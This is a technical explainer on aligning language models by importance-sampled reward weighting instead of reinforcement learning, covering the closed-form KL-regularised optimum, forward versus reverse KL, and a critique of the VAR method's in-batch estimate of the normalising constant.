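# Aligning language models by importance sampling instead of reinforcement learning, and the variance that limits it

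## Background: the target distribution and how reweighting reaches it

Aligning a language model usually means training it further to make responses people prefer more likely and those they object to less likely. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to score responses, then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

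The exact solution to that optimisation problem is the starting model's distribution over responses, with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its score and the results rescaled to sum to one. This suggests a way to train the model without reinforcement learning, which is to draw responses from the starting model, weight each one by that exponential function of its score, and train on the weighted responses as one would on any other text. Statisticians call the weighting step importance sampling. Its known weakness is high variance, because a few heavily weighted responses can largely determine the estimate.

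### Language models, rewards and the objective

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After any stretch of text it gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The mathematics is easiest to follow if we treat a language model as a probability distribution over complete sequences, as Korbak (2024) does in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. Most of the argument requires only this distribution.

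Ordinary training on text is maximum likelihood. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and search for the parameters $\theta$ under which those responses are as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The model that comes out of this stage usually serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Good demonstrations are expensive, though, so the next stage relies on judgements instead. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, write as

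$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\exp(r(x,y))+\exp(r(x,y'))}$$

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. For mathematics and programming, a checker that verifies the answer can replace the reward model.

Why not simply maximise the expected reward? Because the best solution to that problem is a model that gives its highest-scoring response every time. Korbak calls this distribution collapse and points out that neither a perfect reward function nor perfect exploration would prevent it. The standard remedy is a penalty on distance from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

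$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is the average, over draws from $p$, of the log of how much more probable the draw is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is also lopsided: swapping $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number.

The KL-regularised objective, for one prompt and any candidate distribution $q$ over responses, is then

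$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The temperature $\beta$ sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) still gives this objective as the standard one for reinforcement learning on language models, both for RLHF and for reasoning models.

### The optimum in closed form

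The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one sum:

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reward is the same thing as $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

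$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*$ for the denominator gives

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $q=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and the best attainable value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, emphasizes that this argument uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative and needs no calculus. *Learning When to Think* (2026) follows the more common textbook derivation, which adds a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, sets the derivative to zero and gets the same formula.

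The conditions are mild. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists them as a finite $Z$, finite expectations and divergences, and distributions that give positive probability to the same responses. $Z$ is finite whenever the reward is bounded above. The formula also implies that a response with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has zero probability under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes KL-regularised alignment as reweighting responses that the base model already supports.

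None of this mathematics is new. Physicists know $\pi^*$ as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman traces the same form through control theory (Kappen in 2005, Todorov in 2007) and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (Ziebart in 2010), and judges that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak reads it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. This reading is useful because it separates choosing the wrong target, when the reward misses what people care about, from approximating the right target badly. The choice between reweighting and reinforcement learning mainly affects the quality of the approximation.

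Some developers prefer to cap the KL divergence from the reference model rather than penalize it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the distribution with the highest expected reward under a given cap is again unique and has the form of $\pi^*$, with $\beta$ set so that the divergence equals the cap. They also prove that any other model under the same cap whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum diverges from $\pi^*$ by at most $\varepsilon/\beta$ nats. A method therefore cannot match the optimal trade-off while producing a very different distribution, which makes $\pi^*$ a sensible yardstick for every method.

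The closed form holds for a penalty on the KL divergence over whole responses. However, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Zhang and Ba describe as the predominant algorithm for training reasoning models, penalises divergence token by token. The two penalties have different gradients because only the whole-response penalty accounts for each token's effect on the divergence of all the tokens after it. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level version for long chains of reasoning. So $\pi^*$ is the exact solution of the stated objective, but a particular reinforcement learning run may not end there.

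### Why nobody can compute Z for text

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ responses of exactly 20 tokens, and real responses are hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Each term would also need its own call to the reward model.

The missing constant also prevents direct sampling from $\pi^*$. For any single response, one can easily calculate $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$, and the ratio of two such values gives the relative probability of the two responses under the target. But a language model writes one token at a time. Sampling from $\pi^*$ this way would require the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all possible continuations under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ after each token, which means computing the same kind of intractable sum for every prefix.

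What rescues the situation is that $Z$ is also an average over responses from the reference model:

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

An average is something one can estimate from a sample.

### A worked example with four responses

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and let $\beta=1$.

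| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Target probability | Reward weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.404 | 0.43 | 2.26 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.17 | 16.7 |

The products sum to $Z\approx 3.27$, and dividing each product by $Z$ gives the target. The last column is the reward weight,

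$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

which is the factor by which the target raises or lowers the probability of a response. Response D has the best score, and the reference model gives it once in a hundred tries. Under the target it comes up about once in six.

Moving from the reference model to the target raises the expected reward from 0.72 to about 1.78. The target's divergence from the reference model is about 0.60 nats, so its objective is 1.18, which equals $\log Z$, as derived. A model that always answers D would earn a reward of 4, but its divergence from the reference model is $\log 100\approx 4.61$ nats, so its objective is $-0.61$, lower than the 0.72 of the reference model without any training.

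The balance depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, the same four responses have target probabilities of about 0.01, 0.05, 0.24 and 0.69, and the weight on D rises from 16.7 to about 69. As $\beta$ grows, every weight approaches 1 and the target approaches the reference distribution.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Since KL divergence is lopsided, there are two ways to fit a model $\pi_\theta$ to the target. Forward KL puts the target first, and maximum likelihood on responses from the target minimises it:

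$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi_\theta)=\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

Reverse KL puts the model first, and KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises it, by the identity from the derivation with $q=\pi_\theta$:

$$J(\pi_\theta)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

(The penalty inside the original objective, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is a different quantity. It measures distance from the reference model, whereas both divergences here measure distance from the target.)

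If the model can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, the two fits have the same solution. A finite neural network generally cannot, and then the solution depends on the direction of the KL divergence. In the example, suppose a model never produces D and divides D's probability among the other three responses in proportion to their target probabilities. Its reverse KL is only about 0.18 nats, because the average is over the model's own responses, which never include D. Its forward KL is infinite. Maximum likelihood therefore severely penalizes a model for missing responses that the target contains, while reinforcement learning with this objective penalizes it for producing responses that the target makes unlikely.

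Reverse KL averages over responses from the model in training, which changes with every update. Forward KL instead averages over responses from $\pi^*$, which is fixed but can't be sampled from directly. Importance sampling estimates this average by reweighting samples from another distribution.

### Importance sampling and its self-normalised form

For any quantity $f(y)$, an average under the target equals a weighted average under the reference model:

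$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[f(y)]=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x,y)\,f(y)\big]$$

Setting $f(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ turns the maximum likelihood problem on the target into a weighted one on the reference model's own responses:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

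Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves that this reward-weighted fine-tuning is exactly equivalent to fitting the optimum of the KL-regularised objective by minimising forward KL. The distribution that supplies the samples, called the proposal, need not be the reference model. With another proposal $q$, the weight becomes $\pi^*/q$, and the equivalence holds as long as $q$ gives positive probability to everything the target does. Korbak also reweights samples from a proposal to estimate $Z$, and observes that the estimate's precision depends on the sample size and the quality of the proposal.

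The weights still contain $Z$. The usual fix is to divide each exponentiated reward by the sum over the sample. For responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from the reference model,

$$\hat w_i=\frac{\exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(r(x,y_j)/\beta)}$$

and $Z$ cancels. This is self-normalised importance sampling. The denominator is itself an estimate, which biases the result slightly, but the bias vanishes as $N$ grows. Imagine a hundred draws from the example that happen to fall exactly in proportion: 50 of A, 30 of B, 19 of C and one of D. The exponentiated rewards add up to about 327, and the shares of the four responses come out at 0.15, 0.25, 0.43 and 0.17, the target probabilities. The single copy of D carries a sixth of the total weight.

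Dropping $Z$ doesn't move the maximum for a single prompt, because $Z$ is then a constant factor, but with many prompts it changes the objective. Fan's version for finite samples drops it and sums $\exp(r/\beta)\log\pi_\theta$ over all prompts and responses. This weights each prompt's divergence by its own $Z(x)$, so at $\beta=1$ a prompt whose scores all run 3 points higher counts about 20 times as much. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of their scores, so the extra weight may be accidental. A model flexible enough to match every target exactly would still reach the right solution, but any other model will give up accuracy on low-scoring prompts for accuracy on high-scoring ones. Jiao and colleagues keep the factor $1/Z(x)$ in their objective, and self-normalising within each prompt has approximately the same effect.

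Reinforcement learning also uses an importance weight, which can be confused with the reward weight. This policy ratio, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$, is the probability of a response under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that produced it. It corrects for changes in the model since the samples were generated. The reward weight corrects for sampling from a distribution other than the target, and it does not depend on $\theta$. In the example, at the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ is the reference model and all four policy ratios are 1, while the reward weights already range from 0.31 to 16.7. For responses from the reference model, the two sets of weights match only once the trained model has reached the target. Korbak's off-policy algorithm uses both in a single update, with the target's unnormalised probability divided by $q$ in one term and $\pi_\theta/q$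 in the other.

### Where the parties disagree

Researchers agree on the formula for $\pi^*$ but disagree on how to get a model to match it with a finite number of samples. Jiao and colleagues propose using only maximum likelihood with importance sampling. Korbak also targets forward KL, but finds that the gradient estimates have the same high variance as those of reinforcement learning, and borrows a remedy from that field. A related problem is that importance sampling needs many samples when the proposal is far from the target. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) addresses this by moving the proposal closer over several rounds.

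Others would give up the weighted likelihood. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) keeps the samples from the reference model and normalises their exponentiated rewards as described above, but then fits the model by minimising reverse KL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead solves the formula for the reward and learns from comparisons, without sample weights. Much of the disagreement is empirical, about how far the target lies from the reference model in the cases people care about and whether a sample of practical size will include responses like D.

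## The case for reweighting: alignment as maximum likelihood

Supervised fine-tuning is comparatively easy to run. It trains one model on a fixed set of texts, and the loss usually falls steadily. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most RLHF pipelines, uses up to four models at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which predicts how much reward to expect. The argument for reweighting is that weighted fine-tuning and KL-regularised reinforcement learning have the same ideal solution, so developers may be able to get the result of reinforcement learning with the simpler setup of fine-tuning.

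### RL-free alignment

Jiao and colleagues make this argument most directly, in a short theoretical note of September 2025. For each prompt, their "RL-free alignment" maximises

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This objective is the weighted likelihood from the previous section with the reward weight written out, so maximising it amounts to maximum likelihood on text from the target distribution. To approximate the average, a developer generates responses from the reference model, scores them, turns the scores into weights and fine-tunes on the weighted responses.

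A comparison of gradients shows what this changes. The weighted objective has the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

and the KL-regularised reward objective has the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

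In the reinforcement learning gradient, both the samples and the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ depend on the current model, so every update needs newly sampled responses. Neither depends on $\theta$ in the weighted gradient, so the developer can generate and score the responses once and train on them for as many passes as seem useful.

The two updates nearly agree when $\beta$ is large. In that case $w\approx 1+(r-\bar r)/\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the reference model, so the first weighted step is approximately the first reinforcement learning step divided by $\beta$. They differ more at smaller $\beta$. In the four-response example at $\beta=1$, reinforcement learning starts by multiplying the gradients for responses A to D by −0.72, 0.28, 1.28 and 3.28, and the weighted loss multiplies them by −0.69, −0.17, 1.26 and 15.7. These multipliers have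 the average subtracted, which doesn't change the expected gradient. Response B scores slightly above average, so reinforcement learning begins by making it more likely, although the target gives B a lower probability than the reference model does (0.25 against 0.30). Later steps would have to undo this. The weighted loss lowers B's probability from the start, and its multiplier for D, the rare response with the best score, is about five times as large as reinforcement learning's.

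Jiao and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning from internal feedback, which replaces the reward model with a measure of the model's own confidence. The usual measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Jiao and colleagues reverse the KL divergence in this measure, and the expected reward for responses of $L$ tokens then becomes a constant minus the entropy of the model's response distribution divided by $L$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and provided that $L\beta>1$, the optimum is

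$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,L\beta/(L\beta-1)}$$

The exponent is greater than one, so the optimum is a sharpened copy of the reference distribution. Weighted maximum likelihood can reach it by weighting each reference response by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/(L\beta-1)}$, without a reward model or annotators. In the example, $L\beta=2$ gives an exponent of 2, and the probabilities of A to D go from 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01 to about 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.0003. The best response almost disappears because the reference model rarely gave it. Jiao and colleagues show that internal and human feedback lead to the same optimum if the reference distribution already equals the distribution that human preferences imply, and if the two penalties match. The first condition is a strong assumption about a model that has yet to be aligned. The entropy formula also treats all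 responses as having the same length.

Their other extension is to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Training adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to a real image $x_0$, giving $x_t$, and fits a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise. Reinforcement learning is awkward here because a diffusion model doesn't give an explicit probability for an image, so nobody can compute the KL penalty directly. One workaround substitutes the ordinary training loss for the penalty, but that is only a bound and may be inaccurate. Weighting avoids the problem. For a condition $c$, such as a caption, the objective is

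$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{Z(c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\varepsilon,t}\Big[\exp(r(x_0,c)/\beta)\,\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c,t)\|^2\Big]$$

Jiao and colleagues write "maximize", which must be a mistake, since a good model makes the squared error small. The images can come from the original training data, so the only new work is to score them.

Jiao and colleagues ran no experiments on any of these versions and don't analyse the variance of the weighted loss. Their only finite-sample result is for soft best-of-N, which applies the same exponentiated rewards when choosing among $N$ responses at generation time. For rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, their proof requires $N$ to be of order $\exp(2r_{\max}/\beta)\log N$. With rewards up to 4, as in the example, that is roughly 31,000 responses per prompt at $\beta=1$ and 170 million at $\beta=0.5$, ignoring constants. This is a sufficient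 condition for the worst case, and real problems may need far fewer responses, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

### The reference model as a prior

Fitting $\pi^*$ accurately is only worthwhile if $\pi^*$ is a good target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that it is, and that the KL penalty has a better justification than its success in practice. They use the Bayesian reading of $\pi^*$ from the previous section, with the reference model as the prior. Divided by $\beta$, the KL-regularised objective is an evidence lower bound, the quantity that variational inference maximises to approximate a posterior. KL-regularised reinforcement learning is therefore a way of doing approximate Bayesian inference, and without the penalty the objective would not measure distance from a posterior.

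The Bayesian view also allows targets that don't come from a graded reward. Suppose a dialogue system must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave as before. Multiplying the reference distribution by 0 for texts with curse words and by 1 for all others, then renormalising, gives a target in which acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities. Discarding bad samples and drawing again reaches the same target without any training, so this view covers both fine-tuning and filtering.

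Korbak and colleagues then question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for the problem. They offer what they call a double dissociation. Maximising reward without a KL term makes language models degenerate into repetitive, low-variety text, while minimising divergence from a target without reinforcement learning works well. Their example of the latter is generative distributional control, which minimises forward KL and performs about as well as KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence minimisation must be responsible for the success. This is good evidence about the objective but weaker evidence about the algorithm, because $\pi^*$ could be the right target and reinforcement learning still the most efficient way to get near it.

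Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account leaves some observations unexplained. One is the 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model during RLHF. The formula for $\pi^*$ partly explains this. If rewards under the reference model are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the target at temperature $\beta$ has an expected reward $\sigma^2/\beta$ above the reference model's and a KL divergence from it of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the square-root pattern. But that relation holds between the targets for different values of $\beta$, and a training run need not pass through those targets.

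Some alignment researchers instead regard the penalty for moving away from the reference model as a hack. On their view, the best response to a prompt is the one that looks best given all the information the model has, and there's no reason for it to be random. If people want ten varied answers, the reward should count variety, since there's no particular reason to expect a distribution learned from web text to have the right amount. These researchers still find the penalty useful because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up with, but they would accept any other method that did the same. With careful tuning, PPO can even work without the explicit penalty, because it already limits the size of each update.

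Defenders of reweighting reply that good rewards may never be available for some of what people most want, such as telling the truth about difficult questions. If the feedback will always be flawed, staying close to existing human text protects against optimising the flaws. And if the model's purpose is to predict text well, the Bayesian reading gives the aligned model a clear meaning, as the original predictor conditioned on some evidence. The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A system that searches the web, runs code and reacts to the results is making decisions, and probably should settle on the best action in each situation. A conversational knowledge base may work better as a faithful distribution over what people write.

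This matters less for reweighting than it might seem. Someone who treats the penalty purely as a budget still wants the most reward for a given KL divergence, and Yang and colleagues' result from the previous section shows that any model close to the best trade-off must also be close to $\pi^*$. But someone who thinks KL divergence from the reference model is the wrong thing to budget would have no particular reason to reproduce $\pi^*$, by weighting or by any other method.

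### Precedents in robotics

Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression in 2007 as a way to learn robot control from rewards. The robot tries actions, the algorithm converts each action's reward into a positive weight, and ordinary regression fits a new controller to the weighted actions. The robot then collects more data with the new controller, and the cycle repeats.

Peng and colleagues revived the idea in 2019 as advantage-weighted regression. Their weights are $\exp(A/\beta)$, where the advantage $A$ is the amount by which an action beats the expected return in that situation, and a separate regression estimates the expected return. Translated to language models, where a whole response is a single action, the weight would be

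$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-V(x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

with $V(x)$ the average reward for the prompt. This replaces $Z(x)$ by $\exp(V(x)/\beta)$, which is easier to estimate and never larger than $Z(x)$. In the four-response example $V=0.72$, so the divisor is about 2.05 where the true $Z$ is 3.27, and every weight comes out about 1.6 times too big. For one prompt that makes no difference to the solution. Across prompts it gives extra importance to those whose rewards vary most, but it does remove the accidental effect of some prompts having uniformly higher scores.

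Both robotics methods update their reference as they go, since each round starts from recently collected behaviour, whereas standard alignment keeps one fixed reference model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* combines the two practices by regularising towards both the original model and the current one, and its objective is again a weighted fine-tuning loss. In its experiments, the method beats RLHF and online preference learning.

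### Variational Alignment with Re-weighting

In *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) turned the weighted objective into a training method for language models, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), and tested it. They begin with two criticisms of earlier methods that, like VAR, avoid generating new text during training.

Du and colleagues object to negative weights. Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), an earlier method that trains on stored responses, multiplies the log-likelihood by an advantage, which is negative for responses that score below expectation. When $w$ is negative, the loss $-w\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ has no lower limit, because training can keep reducing it by driving the probability of $y$ towards zero. Exponentiated rewards are always positive, so the loss can't fall below zero, and the model that minimises it is a proper distribution.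 Du and colleagues make the same objection to DPO. It only partly applies there, because DPO's loss can't fall below zero either, although it keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less likely.

Du and colleagues also object to clipping, which PPO and A-LoL use to keep the policy ratio within a narrow band around 1 so that single updates don't become too large. They argue that this hides small differences in reward, so a clipped method treats responses with rewards of 100 and 99 almost equally. If both responses are equally likely under the reference model, the exact target gives the better one 73% of their combined probability at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$.

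The derivation of VAR follows the now familiar route from forward KL to the weight $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. What is new is the estimate of $Z$. Training data usually contain one chosen response per prompt, and generating more would give up much of the convenience. So Du and colleagues take a batch of $B$ prompts with one response each and pair every prompt with every response in the batch:

$$\hat Z(x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{B}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)\,\exp(r(x_i,y_j)/\beta)$$

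The 2025 algorithm then trains on each prompt's own response with the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)\,\exp(r(x_i,y_i)/\beta)}{\hat Z(x_i)}$$

The main experiments used 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset designed to counter common biases of reward models, such as a preference for long answers. They had first tried the training set that matches their test, but its reward models often scored the rejected response above the chosen one, which seriously weakened the method. The OffsetBias reward model supplied the training rewards. They compared VAR with DPO on 8,200 conversations from a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from pre-trained models and from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table gives average reward scores.

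| Model | Untrained | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.9 | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.3 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 29.1 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.4 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 59.9 | 66.7 |
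| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.0 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (4-bit) | 37.3 | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |

VAR beats DPO on all ten models when training starts from the pre-trained model, and on nine of ten after SFT. Some of the margins are small, and the 0.3-point lead on Llama 3.1 8B is within the run-to-run variation. On the largest model, DPO scores below the untrained model, which suggests that DPO's settings didn't suit that model. The reward model that produced the test scores also supplied VAR's training signal, so a more independent judge is useful. GPT-4 also favoured VAR when it compared the outputs with the preferred answers in the test set. For the already aligned "instruct" version of Llama 3.1 8B, VAR won 71% of these comparisons and DPO won 49%.

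Du and colleagues also trained on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt from various language models, and measured general ability on four benchmarks. On Qwen2.5 7B, VAR averaged 68.4, compared with 62.4 for A-LoL, 57.4 for DPO and 61.8 for the model before training. VAR lowered the score on grade-school mathematics from 86.1 to 74.3, but raised the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 29.3 to 61.4.

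The published version, *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports an average improvement over DPO of 7.16% and describes VAR as more than five times faster than GRPO, with comparable or better results. Much of the saving comes from having no critic, generating no text during training, and being able to store the rewards on disk beforehand. One pass of VAR over the data with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took Du and colleagues about 37 minutes on four A100 processors, compared with 32 for DPO and 28 for plain SFT. Those times exclude the scoring, and pairing every prompt with every response in a batch of eight requires eight times as many reward evaluations as there are examples.

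### What the in-batch weights amount to

There is a serious problem with the estimate of $Z$. Other prompts' responses are almost always absurd as answers to this one. If prompt 1 asks how to boil an egg and the response to prompt 2 explains a clause in a rental contract, the reference model gives that response practically no probability after prompt 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator of VAR's weight by the numerator makes the consequence visible:

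$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\exp\!\Big(\dfrac{r(x_i,y_j)-r(x_i,y_i)}{\beta}\Big)}$$

Suppose that the proper and misplaced responses each have 200 tokens, with average log-probabilities under the reference model of −1 and −1.5 nats per token. Their total log-probabilities are −200 and −300, so the misplaced response is $e^{-100}$, or about $10^{-43}$, times as likely as the proper one. Unless the misplaced response's reward is about $100\beta$ higher, which is unlikely for an answer to a different question, $w_i$ is 1 to dozens of decimal places. The proper response's own reward has cancelled out, and training with a weight of 1 on every response is plain supervised fine-tuning.

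Length can break this pattern, but not helpfully. If the misplaced response has only 40 tokens, its log-probability is −80 even at 2 nats per token, far above the −200 of the proper response. At equal rewards, $w_i$ drops to about $10^{-52}$, and the example contributes effectively nothing to training. A large enough difference in reward, or a small enough $\beta$, could reverse that. But in general the weights would switch between 0 and 1 depending on which responses shared a batch, and long responses would be most at risk of a weight near 0.

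The published version still estimates $Z$ from the batch, using rewards computed in advance for every pairing and a pass through the reference model. The resulting weight depends on the numerator, which in the derivation is $\exp(r/\beta)$ without the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\hat Z$ is an average over the batch and the other responses contribute negligibly to it, the weight approaches $B/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)$, so the reward cancels here too. For the 200-token response the weight would be about $10^{88}$, and the largest weights would go to the responses least likely under the reference model. Training with such weights is impossible, so working code must do something else. Averaging log-probabilities per token, for instance, would bring the ratios back to ordinary sizes and let the rewards affect the weights, but the sum would then no longer estimate $Z$.

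Du and colleagues defend the estimate by measuring its variance, which falls sharply as the batch grows from two to eight and is lower than the variance from drawing the same number of fresh responses from the reference model. But an estimate can have low variance and still be wrong. If rewards are never negative, the true $Z$ is at least 1, yet for the 200-token response with $r/\beta=50$, the batch sum is about $e^{-150}$. An estimate that is always close to zero varies little. The average over fresh responses varies more, but its expected value is the true $Z$.

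Some of the reported results are consistent with nearly constant weights. The benchmark average rose only from 67.5 to 68.3 to 68.4 as the batch size went from 2 to 4 to 8. Du and colleagues take this as robustness, but weights close to 1 at every batch size would produce the same pattern. Models trained with VAR after SFT gave answers about as long as the SFT model's, while DPO doubled the length. In one sample conversation about the size of a car's fuel tank, the SFT model and the SFT-then-VAR model gave nearly the same short answer, with rewards of 31.4 and 31.7. The reward model gave 52.3 to a rambling, repetitive answer from a DPO model, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on its scores. These results don't settle whether the weights were nearly constant. A comparison between VAR and plain SFT on the same responses for the same number of steps would be much stronger evidence, but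 the 2025 reward and benchmark tables have no row for SFT alone.

The choice of data could explain a good part of VAR's advantage over DPO. For the UltraFeedback experiments, Du and colleagues kept only the response with the highest average score of the four for each prompt. This is already a crude form of reward weighting, with a weight of 1 for the top response and 0 for the rest, and fine-tuning on the top responses should improve a model regardless of how VAR then weights them.

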